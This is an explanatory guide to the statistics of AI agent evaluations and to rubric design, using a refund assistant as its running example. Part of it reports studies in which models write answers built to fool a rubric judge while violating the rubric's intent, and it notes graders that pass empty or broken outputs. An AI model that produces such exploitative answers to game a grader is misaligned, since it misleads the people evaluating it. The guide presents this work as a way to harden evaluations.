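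Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run noise on a larger scale. They combined three models with two sets of agent software and two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing its words. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. They estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These figures cover run-to-run noise on the same 500 problems, but not the variation that comes from which problems were chosen.

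Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the runs identical. In one example, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens (the pieces of text a model generates one at a time), then diverged slightly in wording, and only one solved the problem. The setting can also change the system being tested. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature but 20.4% at zero when running in the simpler agent software. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this can turn variation between attempts into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't remove.

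The choice of test cases would affect scores even if every run gave identical results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Each score would have a standard deviation of about five across different sets of 100 questions, so the result is weak evidence that the second model is better. Wang accepts that only run-to-run noise matters when evaluators care about those particular questions, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public.

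### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Suppose the rival refund product passes 184 of 200 cases, or 92%, against the assistant's 88%. If each product had run on its own set of independent cases, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or 3.0 points. The 4-point difference would have a margin of error of 5.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

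If both products ran on the same 200 cases, the shop can compare them case by case. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of this shared effect cancels out of the difference. Suppose the rival passes 10 cases that the assistant fails and fails 2 that the assistant passes. On the other 188 cases the two get the same verdict. The standard error of the difference is then

√(12 − 8² / 200) / 200 = 0.017,

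or 1.7 points, and the interval for the rival's lead runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 points. The variants still need care. If all 10 cases come from two scenarios, the rival has shown an advantage in only two kinds of situation, and the shop should use a clustered standard error for the differences as well.

Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need

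n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

independent cases, where v is the variance of the difference between the two scores on a case. With the disagreements above, v is 0.0584, and detecting a 4-point difference takes about 287 cases. Without pairing, it would take about 880 for each product. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even with no run-to-run noise, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

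Repeated attempts help more in a paired comparison than with a single pass rate, because pairing removes much of the variation between cases and run-to-run noise makes up more of what remains. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise was usually the larger part of the noise in paired differences. In a typical comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis uses neither pairing nor repeats. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

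### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

A score's interval should include uncertainty from the choice of test cases only if the score is meant to describe performance beyond those cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

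The shop needs generalized accuracy, because future customers won't send the same 200 requests. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a regression evaluation, because its cases stay the same. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. An engineer who used those wide intervals in a regression evaluation could dismiss a real decline as noise.

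Keller and colleagues also tested the *generalized linear mixed model*, which other fields already use. It estimates the probability of a correct answer from a language model's ability and an adjustment for each question, assuming that the adjustments follow a common distribution. They applied it to 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For generalized accuracy, it gave similar estimates to simple averages but narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on the statistical model's assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

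The method also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the table problems produced more consistent answers across attempts at the same question, but performance varied more from question to question. Extra attempts would therefore add more precision to the logic score, and extra questions would add more to the table score.

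### Cases that carry little information

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, also gives each case a difficulty. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, puts a system's ability θ and a case's difficulty β on the same scale:

probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A system with an ability of 2 passes a case of difficulty 2 half the time, a case of difficulty 0 about 88% of the time, and a case of difficulty −3 about 99.3% of the time. An attempt with pass probability p gives p(1 − p) units of information about ability. This is highest at 50%, where a small change in ability changes the pass probability most. One attempt at a 50% case gives as much information as about 38 attempts at a 99.3% case. A saturated test set therefore separates systems poorly, as do cases that every system fails.

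*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) selects cases on this principle, using a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. The method covers four abilities, including refusing harmful requests and following instructions with several constraints. The researchers made candidate cases by adding complications, such as a role-play or a length limit, to plain requests. They ran nine reference models 40 times each on every candidate and kept the cases that at least one model passed 20% to 80% of the time. The average pass rate would have been a worse filter. A case that eight models always pass and one always fails averages 89% but gives almost no information about the ability of any of the nine. The researchers then used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of each remaining case.

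A new model takes an adaptive test. After each case, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the case that should be most informative at that level. If the new model is much stronger or weaker than the reference models, a search program makes new cases that the new model passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt these cases to place them on the scale.

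The researchers tested five new models on the four abilities and compared the adaptive estimates with estimates from all the stored cases. For models within the range of the reference models, the average gap between the two estimates was 0.13 to 0.24 on the Rasch scale, depending on the ability. For models outside that range, the average gap reached 0.74 before the program added new cases. The reference models are all fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, so leading models may often fall outside the range.

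Selecting cases this way is better suited to comparisons than to release decisions. If the shop kept only the cases that the assistant passes about half the time, the pass rate would be near 50% however well the assistant worked in actual use.

Removing uninformative cases from an existing test doesn't make comparisons more precise. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. The top ten agents all solved 285 of the 500 problems and all failed 51, which left 164 that could distinguish them. When they rescored the top thirty agents on 209 informative problems, the range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Still, none of the 29 pairs of neighbouring agents differed significantly, because a paired test already ignores cases on which both agents get the same result. Precision improves when evaluators add cases on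 which the agents get different results and one wins more often than the other.

### Tiers on leaderboards

When a test can't separate neighbouring systems, a leaderboard can group them into tiers. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) work down the ranking from the highest-scoring agent and start a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. The leader's score probably includes some good luck, and comparing many pairs creates many chances for a false difference. To correct for both, they repeatedly swap the agents' labels at random within each task and measure how large the gaps become by chance. This keeps the chance of any false split to about 5%.

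On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten agents spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier. The statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between agents ranked next to each other was 1.4. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed a single tier. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents that operate a computer, the seven agents with results for each task formed two tiers.

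Dong and colleagues also looked at five benchmarks that record a quantity, such as a contest score or the speed of a program. They compared each official score with a pass-or-fail score and with a graded score that gives extra credit for beating the reference result, usually a human's. The benchmarks were ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests; SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune, in which agents speed up code; MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions; and METR's tasks.

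| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Tiers by official score | Tiers by pass or fail | Tiers by graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 145 | 40 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 7 | 430 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| AlgoTune | 18 | 154 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR | 20 | 210 | 3 | 3 | not available |
| MLE-bench | 27 | 74 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The tiers cover the top ten models, or all seven for SWE-fficiency. Using a graded score instead of pass or fail made a large difference on ALE-Bench, where nearly half the runs beat the median human and a pass mark set at that level did not show by how much. On MLE-bench, pass or fail already separated the leading models, and the graded score produced one fewer tier than pass or fail did.

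The number of tiers also depends on the statistical rule. Liu and colleagues divided the top thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified into three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 without correcting for multiple comparisons, and into two tiers of 19 and 11 with a correction. Dong and colleagues, using a stricter method, put 23 agents in the top tier. Agents in the same tier may still differ in ability, because failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none.

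### Small test sets and cheap grading

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 cases, which it considers enough because changes to a young agent often have large effects. A paired test can show how large an effect must be for a set this small to detect it. Suppose a change to the assistant fixes six cases and breaks none. If the change had no real effect and each of the six was equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way only 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, of the time. Six cases are 30% of a set of 20 and 12% of a set of 50, so these sets can reveal jumps of that size but not an improvement of 2 or 3 points. Anthropic accordingly says that mature agents may need larger and harder sets. A set of 50 is also too small for the shop's release decision, because a pass rate of 88% would have a margin of error of 9 points even if the cases were independent.

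A second piece of advice, from Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, is to "prioritize volume over quality" by using many automatically graded questions instead of a few human-graded ones, even if the automatic grades are slightly less accurate. Suppose the true pass rate is 88%, and the shop can afford either 100 cases with perfect human grading or 1,000 with a model judge. Human grading gives a margin of 6.4 points. If the judge wrongly fails 2% of good results and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones, the expected score is 0.88 × 0.98 + 0.12 × 0.20, or 88.6%, with a margin of 2.0 points, so the larger set is clearly better.

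But if the judge passes half of the bad results, the expected score rises to 92.2% with a margin of 1.7 points, and the interval no longer includes the true rate. Adding cases would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The advice therefore holds when the judge's errors are small compared with the margin and the added cases are new situations rather than variants of old ones.

A judge's errors can also distort comparisons if they affect some systems more than others. Dong and colleagues used results from stricter tests of the code submitted by the top thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's solutions that had passed the original tests, and these rates differed between agents by more than chance would explain. Neighbouring agents in the top ten were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

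## Writing the rubric

Some of a judge's mistakes come from its criteria. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return window when a shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. A model judge scoring answers on whether they are "helpful, factual, and clear" may well give it a high score. Testing more cases would only repeat the mistake, so the shop has to write better criteria.

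### One overall judgement or separate criteria

The shop could have its judge read each attempt and decide whether the assistant handled the request well. This takes little effort, and the judge can react to problems nobody foresaw, such as an insult in an otherwise correct reply. But the judge decides what matters, and a fail doesn't show what went wrong. With separate criteria, the shop sets the standard in advance and can count failures by type. If most of the 24 failed attempts lacked an identity check, the engineers would know where to start. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a growing number of benchmarks that have adopted separate criteria out of dissatisfaction with overall scores.

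Long lists of criteria tend to overlap, especially when a language model writes them. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, used a dataset of model-written criteria in which most examples had at least seven. They randomly removed up to three per example and retrained a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Its accuracy, originally 95.65%, fell by at most 0.42 percentage points. Overlapping criteria also count the same fault several times in a rubric that adds up points. The shop could use a few distinct criteria, plus one question about any serious problem they don't cover.

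### General criteria and criteria for each case

A general criterion, such as "the assistant checks the customer's identity before paying", applies to every refund. The shop writes it once and can compare its results across cases. But a general criterion can't contain the answer to a particular case. If the judge has to check that the refund is "correct", it must work out the amount itself and may make the same error as the assistant. A criterion written for the kettle case can instead require a refund of $60.

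Many rubrics combine criteria shared across cases with criteria written for a single case. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. In a pilot, most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, as shorter lists missed important content and longer ones included minor details. About 42% of the criteria are unique to one case, while others, such as those on communication and safety, recur. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models design English lessons, has three layers of criteria. Universal criteria cover data privacy, suitability for the learner's age and similar matters, shared criteria apply to all tasks that test the same skill, and task criteria apply to a single task. The task criteria are independent of the shared ones so that a model can't earn points twice for the same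 thing.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a large example of criteria for each case. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and a model must write the next reply in each. According to Zheng and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for it, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a model judge decides separately whether the reply meets each one. The score for a conversation is

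score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a conversation in which a clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose joint is still bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. Their company's assistant gave this result:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
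|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **25 available** | | **−3** |

The score is −3/25, or −0.12. The two criteria about calling for help form a scale. The same reply would have scored 0.68 if it had opened with the call for help, and 0.28 if the call had come only at the end.

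Evaluators also have to decide what to do with negative scores. The code that Ravichandran and colleagues print raises each negative score to zero, so a harmful reply can score the same as a useless one. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), however, the official method keeps negative scores for individual conversations and limits only the overall average to between 0 and 1. If one conversation scored −0.12 and another scored 0.80, the average would be 0.34 by the official method and 0.40 with the printed code.

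HealthBench is still in use, and has a section in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26 for the model GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI has also released HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases based on clinicians' work. About a third of these come from physicians trying to expose weaknesses in models, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 without it, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 66.2 for a specialised medical model, but scores from different evaluators are comparable only if the evaluators adjust for reply length in the same way.

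A physician score of 43.7 can reflect omissions more than errors, because a rubric can list many more useful points than a doctor would normally put in one reply. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases and other physicians grade the answers, the average answer met only 10.19 of the 30 criteria. The base model for Cura 1T also lost points on HealthBench mainly by leaving out required content, and much less often by triggering penalties. A rubric made up mostly of positive criteria therefore favours long replies, and HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

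### Yes-or-no items and scales

HealthBench uses yes-or-no criteria. Edgell and colleagues do too, and chose them over rating scales to make human reviewers and model judges easier to calibrate. On a scale from 1 to 5, two judges can agree on what happened and still give a 3 and a 4. With a yes-or-no item, they have only one boundary to agree on.

However, a yes-or-no item doesn't record how wrong an answer is. A refund of $59 and a refund of $600 both fail a criterion that requires $60. That may be acceptable for the refund, but an explanation can be partly good. The shop could score the explanation from 0 to 2 and describe each level in words. Or it could use separate yes-or-no items for whether the assistant states the decision, gives the relevant rule and says when the money will arrive. Splitting makes the verdicts easier to check, but the explanation then counts as three items in the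 total, so the shop has to set the weights accordingly.

### Weights, penalties and critical failures

Suppose the shop uses five criteria for the kettle case and compares two attempts. In attempt A, the model pays the right amount but never checks who is writing. In attempt B, it checks, pays and explains correctly, but it is curt and doesn't send a confirmation.

| Criterion | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Attempt A | Attempt B |
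|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $60 | 1 | 10 | Met | Met |
| Checks identity before paying | 1 | 8 | Not met | Met |
| Gives an explanation that matches the policy | 1 | 4 | Met | Met |
| Sends a confirmation | 1 | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Is polite | 1 | 1 | Met | Not met |
| **Score with equal weights** | | | **4/5 = 80%** | **3/5 = 60%** |
| **Score with unequal weights** | | | **17/25 = 68%** | **22/25 = 88%** |

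Equal weights give the higher score to the attempt that could have paid a stranger. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their equally weighted criteria, which don't reflect how serious each clinical error is. Equal weights are simple, though, and easier to defend than unequal ones, which need a justification. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for letting physicians set weights without a transparent reason for ranking one point above another. The shop could base its weights on costs. If a wrong refund costs $60 and a missing confirmation leads to a support call that costs $12, weights of 10 and 2 are reasonable.

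Small differences in weight may not matter much. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) gives numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times the weight of its other criteria. In one judge's scores, the gap between the systems was 0.103 on a two-point scale with these weights and 0.109 with equal ones. Weights this close to equal could hardly have changed the result much, but ratios of 10 to 1 can, and they matter most when a score has to clear a fixed threshold.

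Negative points suit faults that most attempts avoid, such as inventing a rule. If the shop instead gave 5 points for each of five faults avoided, an assistant that did nothing would earn 25 points. Penalties also discourage an assistant from padding its replies with doubtful claims that might meet more criteria. If the shop deducted 10 points for paying an unidentified person, Attempt A's score would fall from 68% to 28%.

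In a long rubric, an attempt can make up for even a large penalty by earning points elsewhere. Some errors should therefore count as critical failures, which no number of other points can offset. The health checkup framework records these separately so that they don't get averaged away. PhysicianBench, one of the benchmarks in *InclusionMed* (2026), treats every checkpoint as critical and passes a case only if the model meets them all. The shop might choose just two critical failures, paying the wrong person and paying a refund that isn't due. A short list is safer because each critical criterion gives the judge another chance to fail a good attempt by mistake. Code can check for both of the shop's critical failures in its database, which removes much of that risk.

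### Five properties of a good criterion

Roy and colleagues, who work at Amazon, test whether each criterion has five properties. It should cover one behaviour, contain no contradictions, and rely only on evidence the judge can see. It should also describe high and low scores concretely enough to apply, and make clear when it applies. Suppose the shop's first draft includes this criterion: "The assistant handles the refund fairly, follows the policy and leaves the customer satisfied." It has problems with all five:

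| Property | Problem in the draft | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | It mixes the decision, the assistant's conduct and the customer's reaction | Keep the refund amount and move the rest to other criteria |
| Consistency | A correct refusal follows the policy but may leave the customer dissatisfied | Let the policy alone determine the result |
| Observability | The record may not show how the customer feels | Use the final state of the order database |
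| Usable score descriptions | "Fairly" sets no boundary between a pass and a fail | State exactly what passes and what fails |
| Clear scope | Some claims lack a fact needed for a decision, such as the delivery date | Cover only claims with enough information |

The shop could replace it with this:

> This criterion applies when the available information is enough to decide the claim. An attempt passes if the total refund in the order database at the end equals the amount due under the policy, including zero when nothing is due. Otherwise it fails, regardless of the assistant's messages.

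The case file should state the amount due, so the judge only has to compare two numbers. Sending the money to the right person and asking for a missing date are separate behaviours, and each needs its own criterion.

The scope of each criterion also affects how the score is calculated. If a criterion doesn't apply, the shop should leave it out of the total, but if the assistant ignores part of a request, the criteria for that part should still count. The health checkup framework redistributes the weight of criteria that don't apply but gives zero for any part of a question the system leaves unanswered, so a system can't raise its score by skipping the hard parts.

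These properties are worth checking, but they don't guarantee a useful rubric, because a criterion can be clear and still measure something people care little about. Roy and colleagues had three language models vote on whether criteria from several automatic methods had each property. Criteria from one method, AutoRule, averaged only 2.12 of the five properties, while Roy and colleagues' own first set averaged 4.21. Yet judges using AutoRule's criteria correctly predicted which of two answers people preferred in 68.2% of cases, compared with 65.0% for judges using Roy and colleagues' set.

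### Answers that exploit the wording

A judge can also apply a clear criterion literally and reward an answer that defeats the criterion's purpose. Roy and colleagues tested this with three language models. For each criterion, the first model wrote 500 answers designed to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. The second model scored them from 0 to 10. The third, without seeing the scores, labelled the high-scoring answers as genuine or exploitative. The *Verified Fool Rate* is the share of all answers that both scored at least 7 and were labelled exploitative.

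The rate for their first set of criteria was 46.4%. They then gave a language model examples of the judge's mistakes and had it revise the criteria using a fixed list of repairs. These included limiting when a criterion applies, naming things that should earn no credit, capping the score when something essential is missing, and replacing abstract words with observable facts. They accepted a revision only if it made the criterion harder to exploit without making judges agree less on a development sample. The revisions reduced the rate to 36.0%. Agreement between judges, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that handles several judges and graded scores), barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. When they dropped the agreement requirement, the rate fell further, to 29.9%, but alpha fell to 0.488.

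The absolute rates are uncertain because a majority of three human annotators agreed with only 72.7% of the third model's "exploitative" labels, and a better attacker might find exploits that this one missed. The drop is more informative because both sets were measured with the same procedure. The revisions barely changed how accurately judges predicted human preferences (65.0% before, 64.9% after), so resistance to exploitation seems to be a separate quality that testing judges on ordinary answers doesn't measure.

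Agreement between judges doesn't reveal the problem either. Criteria from the Inverse CAI method had higher agreement than those from Auto-Rubric (an alpha of 0.558 versus 0.319) but also a higher fool rate (51.7% versus 29.7%). The shop can run a small version of this test by hand. For the refund criterion, someone might write an attempt in which the assistant announces a $60 refund but never pays it. The draft criterion could let this pass, but the new one explicitly rules it out.

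### Who should write the criteria

Language models can write criteria in seconds, faster and more cheaply than experts. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured what experts add, using 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. They chose pairs that are hard to judge, for example because the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long or looks more polished. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each pair from the instruction, without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping what both annotators agreed on, into a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no items.

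Ordinary model judges chose the preferred answer in only 40% to 47% of pairs, which is worse than guessing because the pairs were chosen to mislead them. Judges that wrote their own criteria reached about 58%, and those given human-written criteria reached roughly 85%. This gap between model and human criteria is probably smaller on easier pairs. The models were good at listing explicit requirements but often missed implied ones, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Giving them more computing power to write criteria brought rapidly diminishing returns.

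Models write better criteria when they can compare answers. Liu and colleagues had a model analyse a preferred and a rejected answer, quote the passages that made the difference, and then write a few criteria. Across three benchmarks, judges using these criteria were on average 5.7% more accurate than earlier rubric-based systems. The method needs pairs for which someone already knows the better answer, so it reduces the need for human judgement but doesn't remove it.

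Criteria written by experts also need checking. *Position* (2026) compared 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines, using a language model and manual checks. It classed 150 as non-clinical. Of the other 985, guidelines supported 881, or 89%, and contradicted 28. The remaining 76 concerned points that the guidelines didn't cover or described as lacking evidence or consensus. A criterion without support in a guideline isn't necessarily wrong, but the 28 contradictions deserve review.

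A second expert can find such problems, and a third can help settle disagreements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that when physicians checked whether replies met HealthBench criteria, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties. At the shop, the employee who now approves refunds could draft the criteria, and a fraud specialist could review them. An engineer should confirm that the judge will see the evidence it needs. A language model could suggest additions, but the people who know the policy should decide which to keep.

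### Criteria drift

Even experts rarely get a rubric right before they have seen some results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied nine practitioners who used a tool for writing criteria and building automated judges. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. They added new ones when they found unexpected faults and reinterpreted old ones as they saw more examples. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* and argued that people can't fully define some criteria before seeing what a system produces.

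This seems to conflict with RubricBench, where annotators wrote criteria without seeing any answers so the answers couldn't bias them. Both concerns are reasonable, and evaluators can address them at different stages. Zhang and colleagues themselves tested some finished rubrics on answers the annotators hadn't seen. Edgell and colleagues wrote their tasks in batches of up to 144 and used experts' comments on each batch to improve the next, which also helped them notice drift.

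Suppose the shop's employee grades an attempt in which the assistant offered store credit instead of a refund. The rubric doesn't mention store credit, and the employee passes the attempt. After several more such cases, the employee decides that customers are entitled to their money and starts failing these attempts. The verdicts now depend on the order in which the employee saw the attempts. The shop should add a rule about store credit and regrade the earlier attempts. Regrading could decide the release, because changing seven passes to fails would lower the pass rate to 84.5%.

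Revising the criteria after seeing the final result is as risky as choosing the pass threshold at that point. The shop should revise the rubric as needed while working on its tuning cases, then fix the wording before running the final test. If it finds a real gap in the rubric during the final test, it can report the pass rate under both the original and revised rubrics.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

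A judge should base its verdict on the answer as well as on the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well the criterion alone predicts the verdict. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judge replies by four other models to HealthBench conversations. They then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the conversation or the reply. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of verdict) was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. For two of the four models, however, always predicting the more common verdict would have given higher ordinary accuracy than the classifier did.

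Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be somewhat predictable, because criteria differ in difficulty. Most replies will meet a criterion such as "recommends seeing a doctor", but few will meet one that requires an exact dose. The classifier also linked words such as "fail" and "not" to criteria that the judge marked as not met. HealthBench's penalty criteria often describe faults, and competent replies avoid most faults, so an accurate judge would produce this pattern too. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the judge ignored the replies.

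To test that more directly, Bagaria and colleagues had another small model write two replies for each of 493 criteria, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both right in only 186 pairs (37.7%), gave both the same verdict in 219, and reversed the verdicts in 88. This is much stronger evidence of a bad judge, although some replies may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, and the result for such a small judge is weak evidence about today's leading models.

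They also kept the replies fixed and reversed the meaning of 1,000 criteria. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's. This result is harder to interpret because a reply can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, a reply that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin".

The shop can use the more informative test on its own rubric. For each criterion, someone writes one attempt that clearly meets it and a second that differs only in violating it, and the judge scores both. For the identity criterion, the second transcript could simply omit the check. If the judge gives both attempts the same verdict, the shop should rewrite the criterion and test again. If that doesn't help, it needs a different judge for that criterion.

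## Choosing who or what judges

Every criterion needs a judge that can apply it. Code can confirm that a database shows a $60 refund, but it can't assess whether a customer would understand an explanation of the refund. Anthropic advises teams to use code where possible, models where code isn't enough, and people sparingly, mainly to validate the other judges.

| | Code | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
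| **Can observe** | Anything stored in a fixed form, such as payments and tool calls | Any text it receives, including reasons and tone | The same text, plus background that nobody wrote down |
| **Cost per attempt** | Almost nothing once written | Usually cents | Minutes of paid time |
| **Repeatability** | Same verdict on the same record | Can vary from run to run | Varies between people and over a working day |
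| **Typical errors** | Rejects good work in an unexpected form and misses faults nobody wrote a check for | Accepts partial evidence, adds requirements, favours certain styles | Lapses of attention, gaps in knowledge, differing standards |

Grading with a model can cost much less than paying people to grade. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) reports a cost of $58.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade 40 projects three times each on a 17-category rubric, or about 49 cents per grading. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports that people without special expertise took about six minutes to grade each school essay for the research organisation RAND. At those rates, grading the shop's 200 attempts would cost about $98 with a model or take one person 20 hours.

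### Assigning each criterion to a judge

The shop can assign each criterion to the cheapest judge that can decide it. If the evidence is in the database or the log of tool calls and the rule is exact, code should decide. If the criterion requires interpreting language, but two people who know the policy would nearly always agree, a model can decide. If they would often disagree, a person should decide, and the policy probably needs to be clearer.

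For the kettle case, this gives the following division:

| Criterion | Evidence | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds $60 | Total refunded in the order database | Code |
| Pays the right person | Account that received the money | Code |
| Checks identity before paying | Order of two calls in the tool log | Code |
| Sends a confirmation | Tool log | Code |
| Gives an explanation that matches the policy | Messages and policy text | Model |
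| Is polite | Messages | Model |
| Any disputed verdict | The whole record | Person |

The shop then combines the verdicts. Code runs first, and if it finds a critical failure, such as a payment to the wrong person, the case fails regardless of the model's verdict on the explanation. The model judges the two remaining criteria. Anthropic recommends letting a model judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and the shop can send those cases to a person. It can also send cases where the model's repeated verdicts differ, or where code rejects the refund amount but the model judges that the explanation matches the policy, since the amount in the case file may be wrong. If 15 of the 200 attempts are disputed, a person needs about an hour and a half to review them. The shop must also check some undisputed verdicts, because a model can be wrong every time it judges the same attempt.

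Giving the model fewer criteria to judge also reduces errors. Suppose it judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. If it judges all six criteria, it gets them all right 74% of the time (0.95⁶). If it judges only two and code checks the other four without error, all six are right 90% of the time (0.95²).

### How code fails

Code applies its rule exactly as written. Suppose a customer paid for the kettle with $45 from a card and $15 from a gift voucher, and the assistant correctly refunds both. Code that checks for a single $60 refund will fail this attempt, while code that checks the total refunded will pass it.

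Code can also pass an assistant that does nothing. If the assistant crashes, the database stays unchanged, which is the correct final state for the shop's 80 cases that call for a refusal. A broken assistant could therefore score 40% unless the shop also requires a message that explains the refusal. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the developers of CORE-Bench, the customer service benchmark τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

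The same post separates the causes of Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench. A researcher first replaced the benchmark's standard scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, with Anthropic's Claude Code, which raised the score to 78% under the original grading. The developers then marked eight tasks as correct after checking them by hand and removed one impossible task, which raised the score to 95%. The change of scaffold therefore accounts for 36 of the 53 points, and corrections to the test for 17. The split might have been different if the developers had corrected the test first, because with the old scaffold the model may not have reached the answers that the grading code was wrongly rejecting.

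Some of the grading errors came from how the developers decided how close an answer had to be. They had run each task three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain a new result 95% of the time. The method was reasonable, but when all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, so the code rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Such faults had been hard to see when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to encounter them.

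Correcting one agent's grades but not the others' makes their scores harder to compare. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually corrected score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% with the same scaffold before any correction, so it is fairer to compare that score with Opus 4.5's uncorrected 78%.

A check can also go wrong because its author didn't foresee a solution, as when Opus 4.5 failed the airline test by finding a loophole. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy booking. The airline's policy forbade this, so the test expected a refusal. But the policy also let customers with any booking change cabin, and let those in higher cabins change flights. Opus 4.5 therefore proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights, which Anthropic considers legitimate.

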